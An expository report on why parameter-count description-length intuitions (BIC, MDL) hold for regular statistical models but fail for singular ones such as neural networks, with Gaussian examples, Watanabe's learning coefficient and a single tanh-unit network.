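# Why description-length intuitions from regular statistical models fail for neural networks

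## Description length, identifiability and Fisher information

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a method of statistical inference that treats learning as data compression. It selects the explanation that minimizes the combined length of the explanation and the data encoded with its help. Jorma Rissanen published the first papers on it in 1978 and 1983, and it remains the usual way to quantify Occam's razor.

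In classical statistical models, each adjustable parameter adds about ½ log n to the description length of n observations, and a Bayesian comparing two models that fit equally well comes to prefer the one with the shorter description. This formula holds only if different parameter values give different probability distributions and every small change in the parameters alters the distribution at second order. Neural networks meet neither condition, but people often apply the same intuition to them when reasoning about why networks generalise or which solutions training favours.

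Logarithms below are natural unless marked otherwise, so formulas give lengths in nats; examples are in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Probability distributions as codes

A code assigns each possible message a string of zeros and ones, called its codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends without separators. Short codewords are scarce because there are only two strings of length one and four of length two. Likely messages are scarce in the same way, since at most two can have probability 1/2 or more, and at most four can have probability 1/4 or more.

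Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls the correspondence between probability distributions and prefix codes the most important observation of his tutorial. For every distribution P on a finite or countable set, there is a prefix code that uses −log₂ P(x) bits for outcome x, rounded up to a whole number. Every prefix code also corresponds to a distribution, possibly one whose probabilities sum to less than one. For example, four equally likely outcomes take two bits each. The rounding hardly matters, because encoding a long sequence as one block adds at most one bit in total. For continuous data, a density replaces P and the data are recorded at a fixed precision.

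No code shortens most sequences. A code can save more than k bits on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the binary sequences of a given length, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on fair coin tosses is below one in a million. Data with a short description therefore always belong to a small subset of the possible sequences.

Coding with the wrong distribution has a price. Take a coin that lands heads one time in five. The code built for this coin spends 2.32 bits on heads and 0.32 bits on tails, or 0.72 bits per toss on average; the code built for a fair coin spends one bit on every toss. The gap of 0.28 bits per toss (author's arithmetic) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution q to the fair coin p:

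D(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)]

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It adds up with each toss, so over a thousand tosses the fair-coin code uses about 278 extra bits.

### Naming a distribution before using it

A receiver can decode the data only if it knows which distribution the sender used to encode them, and the sender usually chooses that distribution after seeing the data. A two-part code therefore sends the name of the distribution first, then the data encoded with it. In Grünwald's example, there are nine candidate coins, with heads probabilities 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. The sender picks the coin that fits the tosses best, names it in log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, and then encodes the tosses using that coin's probabilities.

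The redundancy of the message is its length beyond what the true distribution would have needed. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, write it as

R = length of the name of p + Σ log [q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the n observations. If one of the nine coins is the true one, redundancy never exceeds 3.2 bits, however many tosses follow. Most statistical models, however, contain a continuum of distributions, and no code has a finite codeword for each. The two sides have to round. How finely they should round depends on the number of observations, and the cost of a parameter comes entirely from that rounding.

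### Statistical models and their parameters

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter vector w with d entries. For example, the normal distributions N(w,1), with mean w and variance 1, form a model with d = 1.

This usage differs from the one common in machine learning, where "the model" means a network with its trained weights. In the statistical sense, such a network is a single distribution, and the model is the architecture with all the weights it could have. A network that outputs numbers does not define a distribution by itself, so *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the output. Minus the log-likelihood then equals half the squared error plus a constant. Language models do not need this step because they already output a probability for each possible next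 token, and the product of the probabilities of the tokens in a text is the probability of the text.

A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions. N(w,1) is identifiable, but a network with two hidden units of the same kind is not, because swapping the units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged for every input.

### The Fisher information matrix

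Identifiability concerns whether the distribution changes when the parameters do. The Fisher information matrix concerns how fast.

Its usual definition starts from the score, the vector of derivatives of log p(x|w) with respect to the entries of w. The score measures how much a small increase in each parameter would raise the log-probability of the observation x. The Fisher information matrix I(w) is the expected outer product of the score with itself, for x drawn from p(x|w):

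I(w)ᵢⱼ = E[ ∂ log p(x|w)/∂wᵢ · ∂ log p(x|w)/∂wⱼ ]

For N(w,1), the score is x − w, so the Fisher information, which is the expected square of the score, is 1. For a coin with heads probability w, the Fisher information is 1/(w(1−w)), which is 4 for a fair coin and 6.25 for a coin that lands heads one time in five.

The same matrix appears when one asks what it costs to code with slightly wrong parameters. For a small displacement δ, and under mild smoothness conditions,

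D(p(·|w) ‖ p(·|w+δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀ I(w) δ

The Fisher matrix converts distance in parameter space into wasted code length. This relation is exact in the Gaussian case, where *Learning under Singularity* (Liu and Suzuki, 2024) computes the divergence from N(0,1) to N(w,1) as w²/2.

The quadratic form on the right cannot be negative. If it is positive for every nonzero δ, the matrix is positive definite, and moving in any direction increases the divergence at second order. If it is zero for some nonzero δ, the matrix is degenerate, but the divergence in that direction can still be positive. For example, the family N(w³,1) is identifiable, but its Fisher information, 9w⁴, is zero only at w = 0. The divergence from the distribution at w = 0 is w⁶/2, which is positive for every other w.

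Conversely, a model can be non-identifiable even when its Fisher information is nondegenerate everywhere. Consider a Gaussian in the plane with unit variance whose mean sits at angle w on a circle of radius 1, and let w run twice around the circle. Each distribution then corresponds to two values of w, but the Fisher information is 1 everywhere. A definition of a well-behaved model has to require identifiability and nondegenerate Fisher information separately.

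### Regular and singular models

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if it is identifiable and has a positive definite Fisher matrix at every parameter vector, and singular if either condition fails. By this definition, N(w,1) is regular, while N(w³,1) and the doubled circle are singular. His list of singular models includes neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models. As a rule of thumb, he writes that a model designed to extract hidden structure from data "naturally becomes singular".

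Other writers, and sometimes Watanabe, use "regular" differently, which matters when comparing their theorems. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a single parameter regular or singular based on the Fisher matrix alone, and calls a model regular if all its parameters are regular, so the doubled circle counts as regular.

Another usage depends on the true distribution. Later in the same paper, Watanabe calls a truth regular for a model if exactly one parameter vector minimizes the divergence from it and the divergence has positive definite curvature there. Liu and Suzuki add that this parameter must not lie on the boundary. The model N(w³,1) meets these conditions when the true mean is 8 but not when it is 0, so a singular model may still behave regularly on some data. *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (2011) also defines its terms for a pair of truth and model, but then lists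 regular cases as a subset of singular ones. Murfet and Wei avoid that ambiguity by using "strictly singular" only for models that are not regular. Below, "singular" has Watanabe's first meaning, that the model as a whole is not regular.

The proportion of parameter space that is degenerate also varies between models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) states that the parameters with degenerate Fisher information form a set of measure zero, although they govern what happens as data accumulate. This fits N(w³,1), but it cannot hold for every network because, as Murfet and colleagues point out, the Fisher matrix of a feedforward network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative input and pass positive input unchanged) is degenerate at every nontrivial weight vector.

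### The volume of nearly correct parameters

When the Fisher matrix is degenerate, second-order curvature no longer determines how finely a sender should round the parameters. A volume can be used instead, for both regular and singular models. Let q be the true distribution, and suppose for now that the model contains it. The near-optimal volume V(ε) is the share of parameter space whose KL divergence from q is at most ε. For N(w,1) with w between −1 and 1 and a true mean of 0, the KL divergence is w²/2, which is at most ε when |w| ≤ √(2ε), so V(ε) = √(2ε).

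The quantity −log V(ε) is then, up to a bounded error, the length of the codeword that identifies a distribution. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a finite grid of distributions, fine enough that each distribution in the model lies within ε of a grid point. They give each grid point a probability proportional to the parameter volume around it, and a codeword whose length is the negative log of that probability. Urdshals and colleagues stress that they chose this weighting deliberately. A code that treated all distinguishable distributions alike would give them codewords of equal length, whereas theirs gives shorter codewords to distributions that fill more of the parameter space. "Simple" here means simple relative to a particular architecture, which sender and receiver both know in advance and whose description does not count toward the code length.

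The right tolerance for n observations is about 1/n. Rounding to a tolerance ε adds up to ε nats per observation, or nε in total, which is one nat at ε = 1/n for any sample size. In the N(w,1) example, a tolerance ten times finer would shorten the description of the data by at most 0.9 nats but lengthen the name by 1.15. A tolerance ten times coarser would shorten the name by 1.15 nats but add up to 9 nats to the description of the data (author's arithmetic). Greater precision would also be spurious, because the best-fitting distribution typically has a divergence of order 1/n from the truth.

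So −log V(1/n) is the number of bits needed to specify a distribution precisely enough for n observations. In the example, this is 6.1 bits for ten thousand observations and 9.5 bits for a million (author's arithmetic).

### The learning coefficient and its multiplicity

What matters for large samples is how quickly V(ε) shrinks. A theorem that Watanabe brought into statistics from the geometry of singularities gives the general form, provided that the divergence is an analytic function of the parameters. As ε goes to zero,

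V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In the N(w,1) example V(ε) is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. A multiplicity above 1 appears in the family N(ab,1), with a and b between 0 and 1 and a true mean of 0: there V(ε) = √(2ε) · (1 − log √(2ε)), and the extra logarithm makes m = 2 while λ stays at 1/2.

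Substituting ε = 1/n gives a redundancy of λ log n − (m−1) log log n, up to a bounded term. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code with this redundancy exists. Their proof assumes independent observations from a finite alphabet, a true distribution inside the model, and a positive lower bound on every probability the model assigns.

In a regular model, the learning coefficient λ is d/2 and m = 1, whichever member of the family is the true one. For a singular model that contains the truth, Murfet and colleagues give d/2 as an upper bound on λ. Urdshals and colleagues write a strict inequality, which is a little too strong under Watanabe's definition because the doubled circle is singular but has λ = 1/2, the regular value for one parameter. Typical networks should have λ well below d/2, but singularity alone does not determine how far below.

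The learning coefficient λ also depends on the data, so it is not an inherent property of a model, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) emphasises. For example, the coefficient of N(w³,1) is 1/2 when the true mean is 8, but 1/6 when the true mean is 0, because the divergence then grows only as the sixth power of w. The model has one parameter in both cases, so a parameter count cannot capture this difference.

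### Free energy as a code length

A Bayesian does not name a single parameter vector. She averages over all of them with a prior density φ(w), and the free energy of the model is minus the log of the averaged probability of the data:

F = −log ∫ p(x₁|w) · … · p(xₙ|w) φ(w) dw

The average over w is a probability distribution on data sets of size n, so F is the length of a code that doesn't encode a parameter. Suppose two coins with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 have equal prior weight, and a single toss lands heads. A two-part code uses one bit to identify the second coin and 0.32 bits to encode the toss, for a total of 1.32 bits. The averaged probability of heads is 1/2, so the Bayesian code uses only one bit (author's arithmetic). Grünwald shows that for a finite or countable set of distributions, the Bayesian code is never longer than the two-part code built on the same prior.

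With equal prior odds, a model whose free energy is 10 bits lower ends up 1,024 times as probable. If "description length" means free energy, a Bayesian prefers the shorter description by definition, for any model, including a neural network. The preference becomes a substantive claim when "description length" instead means something easier to count or picture, such as the number of parameters or the length of a program.

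For regular models theorems justify the parameter count. Watanabe gives the approximation

F ≈ n Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

where ŵ is the best-fitting parameter vector and Lₙ its average loss, minus the log-likelihood per observation. The right-hand side is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Even here the small print is longer than the two conditions suggest. Among the conditions that Grünwald lists for the matching MDL formula is that the best fit must keep away from the edge of the parameter space, and he cites work by Foster and Stine which found the approximation valid, in general, only when the parameters are far fewer than the observations. Many large networks would fail that requirement whatever their geometry.

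Watanabe proves that λ log n replaces (d/2) log n for singular models, with the same correction for multiplicity as in the two-part code. He also writes that neither BIC nor MDL can be used to evaluate such models, yet Urdshals and colleagues later built an MDL code for them. The two positions are compatible if his remark concerns the classical formula. Regularity is needed to get from code length to parameter count, but not for the correspondence between probabilities and code lengths.

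The claim to test is that a Bayesian prefers the model with the shorter description, meaning fewer parameters or a more compact program, when two models fit equally well. For regular models, parameter count and free energy provably agree when the sample is large. The proof does not apply to neural networks, which are not regular.

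## Gaussian models: the regular formula, and what each broken condition changes

The family N(w,1) meets both conditions, and two short calculations show why its parameter adds ½ log n to the description length. Small changes to the family then break one condition at a time. The author calculated the figures in bits that have no named source, assuming a million observations, a tolerance of 1/n and, unless stated otherwise, a uniform prior on [−1,1].

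### Rounding to a grid

Write ŵ for the sample mean, which is the best-fitting value of w. Minus the log-likelihood is then exactly quadratic:

n Lₙ(w) = n Lₙ(ŵ) + ½ n (w − ŵ)²

Suppose the sender rounds ŵ to the nearest point of a grid with spacing s. The interval [−1,1] holds 2/s grid points, so naming one takes log(2/s) nats. The square of the rounding error averages s²/12, so the data take an extra n s²/24 nats on average. The total is

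log(2/s) + n s²/24

and it is smallest at s = √(12/n), or about 3.5/√n. For a million observations that means 577 grid points, 0.0035 apart. The name takes 9.2 bits and the rounding wastes 0.7, which makes 9.9 bits in all. For general n the total is ½ log n minus 0.05 nats. Four times as much data justifies halving the spacing, which doubles the number of grid points and adds one bit to the name.

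Grünwald reaches the same spacing by starting from a grid that is too fine. After n tosses of a coin, the best-fitting heads probability is the number of heads divided by n, so the sender could transmit the number of heads using log(n+1) bits, or 19.9 bits for a million tosses. But the values on this grid are only 1/n apart, so the sender reserves separate codewords for coins too similar to distinguish with n tosses. A spacing of order 1/√n reduces the length to ½ log n bits plus a small constant.

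With d parameters, a rounding error δ adds about ½ n δᵀ I δ to the code length, where I is the Fisher information matrix. A grid spacing of order 1/√n in every direction keeps this extra length bounded. The number of grid points then grows as n^(d/2), so its logarithm is (d/2) log n plus a constant.

This argument uses both conditions. The sender needs a grid spacing as fine as 1/√n only because a positive definite Fisher matrix guarantees that an error of that size, in any direction, lengthens the message by a fixed fraction of a nat. Along a direction where the matrix gives zero, a coarser grid would do. Identifiability affects the number of codewords, because each grid point needs its own codeword only if no distant grid point gives the same distribution.

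### The Laplace approximation

A Bayesian pays the same price without rounding anything. Written with the average loss, the free energy is

F = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

The Laplace approximation replaces n Lₙ(w) by its second-order Taylor expansion around ŵ. The first-order term vanishes because ŵ is a minimum, and what remains under the integral is a constant times a normal density with variance 1/n, whose integral is known. For N(w,1) the expansion is exact. The prior density is ½, so as long as ŵ is not close to −1 or 1 the integral is ½ √(2π/n) times the best achievable likelihood, and

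F ≈ n Lₙ(ŵ) + ½ log n − 0.23

For a million observations, the extra description length beyond the best fit is 9.64 bits. For the same model, the near-optimal volume calculation gave 9.47 bits and the grid gives 9.9. These differences come from constant terms and do not grow with n.

The version for d parameters is

F ≈ n Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I(ŵ) − log φ(ŵ)

In *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, a post introducing Watanabe's theory to a general technical audience, Liam Carroll works through this derivation to find where it needs regularity. He identifies the Gaussian integral as the key step. The integral equals (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of det I, so it exists only if det I is not zero.

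Identifiability is a less visible assumption, made by expanding around a single point. *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* (Balasubramanian, 1996) explicitly assumes one global minimum in the interior of the parameter space, a gap between it and every other local minimum, and a positive definite Fisher matrix at the global minimum. For large n, almost all of the integral then comes from the neighbourhood of that minimum.

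### The constant term

What (d/2) log n leaves out depends on the determinant of the Fisher matrix. Grünwald gives a formula for it, which he credits to Rissanen's work of 1996 and to later papers by Takeuchi and Barron. It concerns the regret of a code, meaning its length beyond that of the best-fitting distribution chosen in hindsight. The smallest regret that a code can guarantee for every data set is, up to a vanishing error,

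(d/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √det I(w) dw

For N(w,1) on [−1,1], the Fisher information is 1 and the integral of its square root is 2, so the regret is log₂ 798, or 9.64 bits, the same as the Bayesian figure. Grünwald interprets the number inside the logarithm as a count of distinguishable distributions. The interval contains infinitely many means, but with a million observations we can distinguish only about 798 of them.

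Balasubramanian derives the determinant from the same idea. He asks how reliably a statistician could tell which of two parameter vectors produced the data, and finds that pairs are easy to confuse when their divergence is below a constant divided by n. The vectors easily confused with a given one fill a region whose volume is proportional to n^(−d/2)/√det I. Where the determinant is larger, these regions are smaller, so the same parameter volume contains more distinguishable distributions. A prior that gives each region equal weight must therefore have a density proportional to √det I, which is Jeffreys' prior. Grünwald shows that with this prior, the Bayesian code length and the smallest guaranteed code length agree up to a vanishing term in the standard families.

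The integral in the formula must be finite, which is why the examples here keep w in an interval. Doubling the interval to [−2,2] adds one bit at every sample size, and on the whole line the regret is infinite. Grünwald's worked coin example mistakenly uses w(1−w) as the Fisher information instead of its reciprocal, which gives ½ log₂ n − 2.67 bits rather than the correct ½ log₂ n + 0.33 bits.

### Four intuitions about regular models

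Four intuitions about description length follow from these formulas, and for regular models with enough data they are sound.

Each parameter adds the same number of bits, about 10 at a million observations, whatever it does in the model. BIC uses this to choose between models. The functional form affects only the constant term. Grünwald mentions Fechner's and Stevens' laws, two psychological laws that relate the strength of a stimulus to its perceived strength. Both have two parameters, but their determinant terms differ by enough to matter in small samples.

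In the Gaussian model, the number of bits needed to specify the mean does not depend on its true value, so a mean of 0.5 takes as many bits as a mean of 0. In the coin model, the Fisher information varies with the probability of heads, but a coin that lands heads one time in five takes only 0.32 bits more to specify than a fair coin, regardless of the number of tosses.

Curvature adds only a correction to the length of the distribution's description, and this correction does not grow with the number of observations. If the mean is 10w instead of w, the Fisher information is 100 times as large and the description is 3.3 bits longer.

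Finally, Grünwald argues that description length and Bayesian model selection favour the same model when n is large, because their code lengths differ by a bounded amount while the extra code length from a worse fit grows in proportion to n. If two regular models fit equally well but have different numbers of parameters, the difference in their code lengths grows as log n, which also outgrows any constant. For example, suppose we compare N(w,1) with the single distribution N(0,1), with equal prior odds and a sample mean of exactly 0. The Bayesian odds favour the parameter-free model by 798 to 1, while the parameter count gives 1,000 to 1.

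### Two parameters for every distribution

Now let the observations follow N(w²,1), with w uniform on the two intervals 1 ≤ |w| ≤ 2. The parameters w and −w give the same distribution, so the model is not identifiable. The other regularity condition still holds, because the Fisher information, 4w², lies between 4 and 16 and is therefore positive everywhere.

Suppose the true mean is 2.25. Then w = 1.5 and w = −1.5 both give the true distribution, and the divergence (w² − 2.25)²/2 is at most 1/n for all w within 0.00047 of either value. Together the two intervals fill 0.00094 of the parameter space, so specifying the distribution takes 10.05 bits. A sender who specifies one parameter, say 1.5 rather than −1.5, can use only half that volume and needs 11.05 bits. The extra bit encodes the sign of w, which the receiver does not need. With a billion observations the figures are 15.03 and 16.03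 bits, so the difference is still exactly one bit.

The duplicates are harmless. Restricting w to [1,2] with a uniform prior removes them and makes the model regular, and it still takes 10.05 bits. The 0.6-bit difference from N(w,1) comes from the different range and slope of the mean, which affect only the constant term in the regular formula.

The integrand has two peaks, so we apply the Laplace approximation around each and add the results. Balasubramanian describes this procedure for any finite number of separate maxima and expects essentially the same conclusions. The sum of k equal peaks is k times one peak, which shifts the free energy by log k but does not change the coefficient of log n.

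The model N(w²,1) is singular, yet its free energy is ½ log n plus a bounded term, as BIC predicts. This qualifies the common warning, stated in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025), that BIC and the related Akaike criterion are not valid for singular models. Watanabe's proof that λ = d/2 assumes that a single parameter minimises the divergence, but the example shows that this assumption is not necessary.

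### A point with zero Fisher information

The family N(w³,1) has the opposite defect: it is identifiable, but its Fisher information is zero at w = 0.

The model is regular at w = 0.5. The true mean there is 0.125, the mean changes at a rate of 0.75 per unit of w, and specifying the distribution takes 9.05 bits. When the true parameter is 0, the divergence at w is w⁶/2, which stays below 1/n for every w between −0.112 and 0.112. That interval is 11 per cent of the parameter space, so specifying the distribution takes only 3.2 bits. Multiplying the number of observations by 1,000 adds 5.0 bits at 0.5 but only 1.7 bits at 0, because the coefficient of log n is 1/2 at 0.5 and 1/6 at 0.

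For one parameter, if the divergence grows like w^(2k) around the truth and the prior density there is positive, Watanabe's definition gives the exponent λ = 1/(2k). The 1/6 above is the case k = 3.

Three of the four intuitions fail here. Two truths in the same model have different description lengths, and the difference grows without limit. A parameter that takes 10 bits for one truth takes about 3 for another. The determinant term, which should be a minor correction, dominates near w = 0. For a true w of 0.01, adding it to the 9.47 bits of N(w,1) gives a codeword length of −2.2 bits, and this length goes to minus infinity as w approaches 0. The actual length at 0.01 is 3.2 bits, because with a million observations this truth is practically indistinguishable from 0.

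The parameter count also fails to predict how strongly Bayesian comparison favors one model over another. Suppose N(w³,1) is compared with the single distribution N(0,1), again with a sample mean of exactly 0. BIC penalizes the first model for its one parameter and predicts odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of N(0,1), but the actual odds are 9.6 to 1.

The degenerate point w = 0 has prior probability zero, but it also affects the description length at nearby values of w. For any fixed w other than 0, the regular coefficient takes over only once n is well beyond 2/w⁶, the sample size at which the tolerance on the mean, √(2/n), has shrunk to the size of the mean itself. That sample size is 128 million for w = 0.05 and two trillion for w = 0.01. Until then, the description length follows the degenerate case. At a million observations, it does so across roughly a tenth of the parameter space.

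High-order flatness is also different from low curvature, and the distinction matters for the literature on flat minima. In the discussion under his post, Carroll compares a divergence of w²/10 with one of w⁴. The parabola is shallow and has λ = 1/2, while the quartic has λ = 1/4 and is flatter near the minimum. At a tolerance of one in a million, the parabola takes 8.3 bits and the quartic 5.0. At one in a hundred, both take 1.7 bits, and at coarser tolerances the parabola takes fewer. Lower curvature reduces the description length by a constant, whereas a higher exponent reduces it by more with each additional observation.

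Without the determinant formula, the bounded part of the free energy is harder to state. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives a general expansion in which a random term follows λ log n and the multiplicity correction. This term keeps varying from one data set to another even as n grows. In N(w³,1) with truth 0, for example, a sample mean one standard error away from zero lowers the free energy, measured from the loss at the true parameter, by 0.27 bits compared with a sample mean of exactly zero. Regular models also have such fluctuations if one measures the loss at the true parameter instead of the best fit, but they have a simple formula for the rest of the bounded part.

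The value λ = 1/6 also depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior for this family is proportional to w², so it has zero density at the degenerate point and restores λ = 1/2. Taking the mean itself as the parameter, with a uniform prior, also restores λ = 1/2. The tanh unit example addresses whether a change of coordinates can do the same for a neural network.

### An unused parameter

The third modification breaks both conditions. Let the observations follow N(w₁,1), and add a second parameter w₂ that does not affect their distribution, with a uniform prior on the square −1 ≤ w₁, w₂ ≤ 1. The model is therefore not identifiable, and the Fisher matrix's diagonal entry for w₂ is zero.

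If the true mean is 0, the nearly correct parameters form a strip along the whole length of the w₂ axis. The strip is as wide as the interval in the one-parameter model, so it fills the same share of the parameter space and the description length is again 9.47 bits. A regular model with two parameters, the Gaussian in the plane with unit variance and mean (w₁,w₂), has a description length of 19.3 bits. This is slightly more than twice 9.47 because the tolerance of 1/n applies to the combined error in both coordinates. BIC gives 19.9 bits for both models, since both have two parameters.

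Carroll calls this case minimally singular. Near the truth, after a change of basis, the divergence is a sum of r squares with positive coefficients and does not depend on the remaining d − r parameters. Integrating over those d − r parameters contributes only a constant factor, so the Laplace approximation works for the other r and gives (r/2) log n. The number r equals the rank of the Fisher matrix at the truth, so one can find it without searching for the right basis.

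Balasubramanian proposed this repair for zero eigenvalues, which he considered the most important difficulty for his expansion. He suggested choosing new parameters so that some run along the degenerate directions, then integrating over those separately. He left examples to later work. The method suits the unused w₂, along which the likelihood is exactly constant, but not N(w³,1), where the zero eigenvalue means only that the likelihood is constant to second order and no parameter is free.

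Counting the rank of the Fisher matrix also fails there. At w = 0 the Fisher matrix of N(w³,1) has rank 0, which would mean that the parameter adds nothing to the description length, but it adds 3.2 bits, and this number grows with n. Carroll makes the same objection to rank with a two-parameter example whose Fisher matrix is zero at the true parameters, although the model clearly depends on its parameters. In general λ lies between r/2 and d/2, so the rank r gives only a lower bound.

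| Model and truth | What fails at the truth | λ | Bits at n = 10⁶ | Bits at n = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(w,1), w = 0 | nothing | 1/2 | 9.47 | 14.45 |
| N(w²,1), w = ±1.5 | identifiability | 1/2 | 10.05 | 15.03 |
| N(w³,1), w = 0.5 | nothing | 1/2 | 9.05 | 14.03 |
| N(w³,1), w = 0 | nondegenerate Fisher information | 1/6 | 3.16 | 4.82 |
| N(w₁,1) with unused w₂, w₁ = 0 | both | 1/2 | 9.47 | 14.45 |
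| Gaussian in the plane, mean (0,0) | nothing | 1 | 19.28 | 29.25 |

### Whether non-identifiability matters by itself

In a comment on Carroll's post, a reader named Leon noted that the post gave no example of a non-regular model whose Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere. He asked whether models are uninteresting if they are non-regular only because different parameters give the same distribution, and whether it would be better not to call them singular.

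Carroll answered that, "unless my topology is horrendously mistaken", if the Fisher matrix is positive definite at every parameter, the correct parameters are isolated points, each with a learning coefficient of d/2. The topology is sound, because the divergence rises quadratically in every direction around each correct parameter, so no other correct parameter can lie nearby. A closed and bounded parameter space can therefore contain only finitely many correct parameters.

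His further claim that all the optimal parameters then have the same free energy is true of the log n term but not of the constant. Suppose two parameter values both give the true distribution and have equal prior density, but the mean changes at rate 1 at the first and rate 3 at the second. At every large sample size, the posterior puts 75 per cent of its probability near the first value and 25 per cent near the second. This split doesn't affect predictions, because both values give the same distribution.

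Another commenter, mfar, distinguished local from non-local repetition. If the copies lie far apart, one can use regular statistics in a region that contains only one of them. No such region exists if every neighbourhood of a correct parameter contains other correct parameters, but then the Fisher matrix is degenerate at that parameter anyway. The unused w₂ is an example. A sender who specified w₂ as precisely as w₁ would waste about ½ log n, which grows with the data, unlike the single wasted bit in N(w²,1).

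So a finite symmetry shifts the description length by a constant, while degenerate Fisher information at the truth changes the coefficient of log n. The coefficient always falls if the prior density is positive there, because the divergence in a degenerate direction rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance. As mfar wrote in the same thread, the coefficient depends on how the divergence behaves around the set of exactly correct parameters, as well as on the set itself. For example, when the true mean is 0, N(w,1) and N(w³,1) both have 0 as their only correct parameter, but the coefficient is three times as large for N(w,1).

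Constants can still be large in a network. One hundred interchangeable hidden units can be ordered in 100! ways, so a sender who specifies a particular weight vector wastes up to 525 bits on their order. If each unit has ten inputs and one output, the network has 1,100 weights, and BIC assigns them about 11,000 bits at a million observations. The ordering accounts for roughly 5 per cent of that.

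mfar noted that reordering is not the only way in which networks repeat their distributions, so the regular formula needs more than this correction. The reordered copies are isolated points only as long as the hidden units differ. When two hidden units have the same incoming weights, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Raising one outgoing weight and lowering the other by the same amount then leaves the distribution unchanged, so the correct parameters form a continuous line.

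## The smallest neural network: one tanh unit

Weights that can drift without changing the output already occur in a network with a single hidden unit. The unit takes a number x, multiplies it by a weight b, applies the hyperbolic tangent (a smooth S-shaped function running from −1 to 1), and multiplies the result by a second weight a:

y = a·tanh(bx) + noise

The noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Gietelink Oldenziel (2021), in *Singular Information Geometry*, calls this model the simplest three-layer network, counting the input and output as layers. Below, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the weights have a uniform prior on the square −1 ≤ a, b ≤ 1. Figures without a named source are the report author's own calculations.

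### One function, a cross of parameters

Since tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), the parameters (a,b) and (−a,−b) always give the same function. This repetition wastes at most one bit, like the sign of w in N(w²,1). But if either weight is zero, the output is zero for every input, so every point on the cross formed by the two axes, where ab = 0, gives the zero function.

The Fisher matrix depends on how fast the mean output changes with each weight. The derivative with respect to a is tanh(bx), and the derivative with respect to b is a·x·sech²(bx), where sech² = 1 − tanh². Averaging their products over the inputs gives the entries:

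I_aa = E[tanh²(bx)]

I_ab = a·E[x·tanh(bx)·sech²(bx)]

I_bb = a²·E[x²·sech⁴(bx)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the determinant is positive if a ≠ 0 and the functions tanh(bx) and x·sech²(bx) are not proportional. Their ratio is sinh(2bx)/(2x), which grows in magnitude with |x| whenever b ≠ 0, so the matrix is positive definite everywhere off the cross. This requires inputs with more than one value of |x|. If the only inputs were x = 1 and x = −1, no amount of data could separate a from b. On the cross the matrix is degenerate, with rank 1 along the arms, where one weight has no effect, and rank 0 at the centre.

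### What the zero function costs

Suppose the true function is zero, so y is pure noise. The divergence is K(a,b) = ½a²·E[tanh²(bx)]. For small b, tanh(bx) is close to bx, so K is close to a²b²/2. Using this approximation on the whole square changes the description lengths below by at most a tenth of a bit.

K is at most ε when |ab| ≤ t, with t = √(2ε). By symmetry it is enough to look at the quarter of the square where both weights are positive. If a ≤ t, every b qualifies, and these points fill an area t. If a is larger, b can be at most t/a, and adding up t/a from a = t to a = 1 gives t·log(1/t). So

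V(ε) = t·(1 + log(1/t))

This is the same volume given earlier for the family N(ab,1), with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. One arm alone would give the same exponent, since one weight is free there and the other behaves regularly. The logarithm appears because the band of nearly correct parameters around each arm widens toward the crossing.

Specifying the zero function takes 3.7 bits at ten thousand observations and 6.5 bits at a million. The regular two-parameter model, the Gaussian in the plane, takes 12.6 and 19.3 bits at the same sample sizes.

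If the true function has ab ≠ 0, the correct parameters are two isolated points with a positive definite Fisher matrix, and λ is 1 again. The formula a²b²/2 no longer helps, because the output of an exactly linear unit depends only on the product ab. Here a and b can be estimated separately because tanh is curved. The effect of the curvature is weak at a = b = ½, where the Fisher information is about 80 times smaller in the direction that roughly preserves ab than in the direction across it. Specifying the function with these weights takes about 13.2 bits at a million observations and 23.2 at a billion, roughly twice the 6.5 and 11.0 bits needed for the zero function, and the gap keeps growing with more observations.

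### Watanabe's volume law and free-energy formula

The volume law, V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1), covers every analytic divergence because of a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Around any point where K is zero, one can find coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which K is a product of powers:

K = u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d)

Converted to the same coordinates, the prior density is a positive function times |u₁|^h₁ · … · |u_d|^h_d. Each coordinate with kⱼ > 0 has an exponent (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* gives λ as the smallest of these exponents over all the coordinate patches, and m as the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. For the tanh unit, K is already a product. Both weights have k = 1 and h = 0, so both exponents are 1/2.

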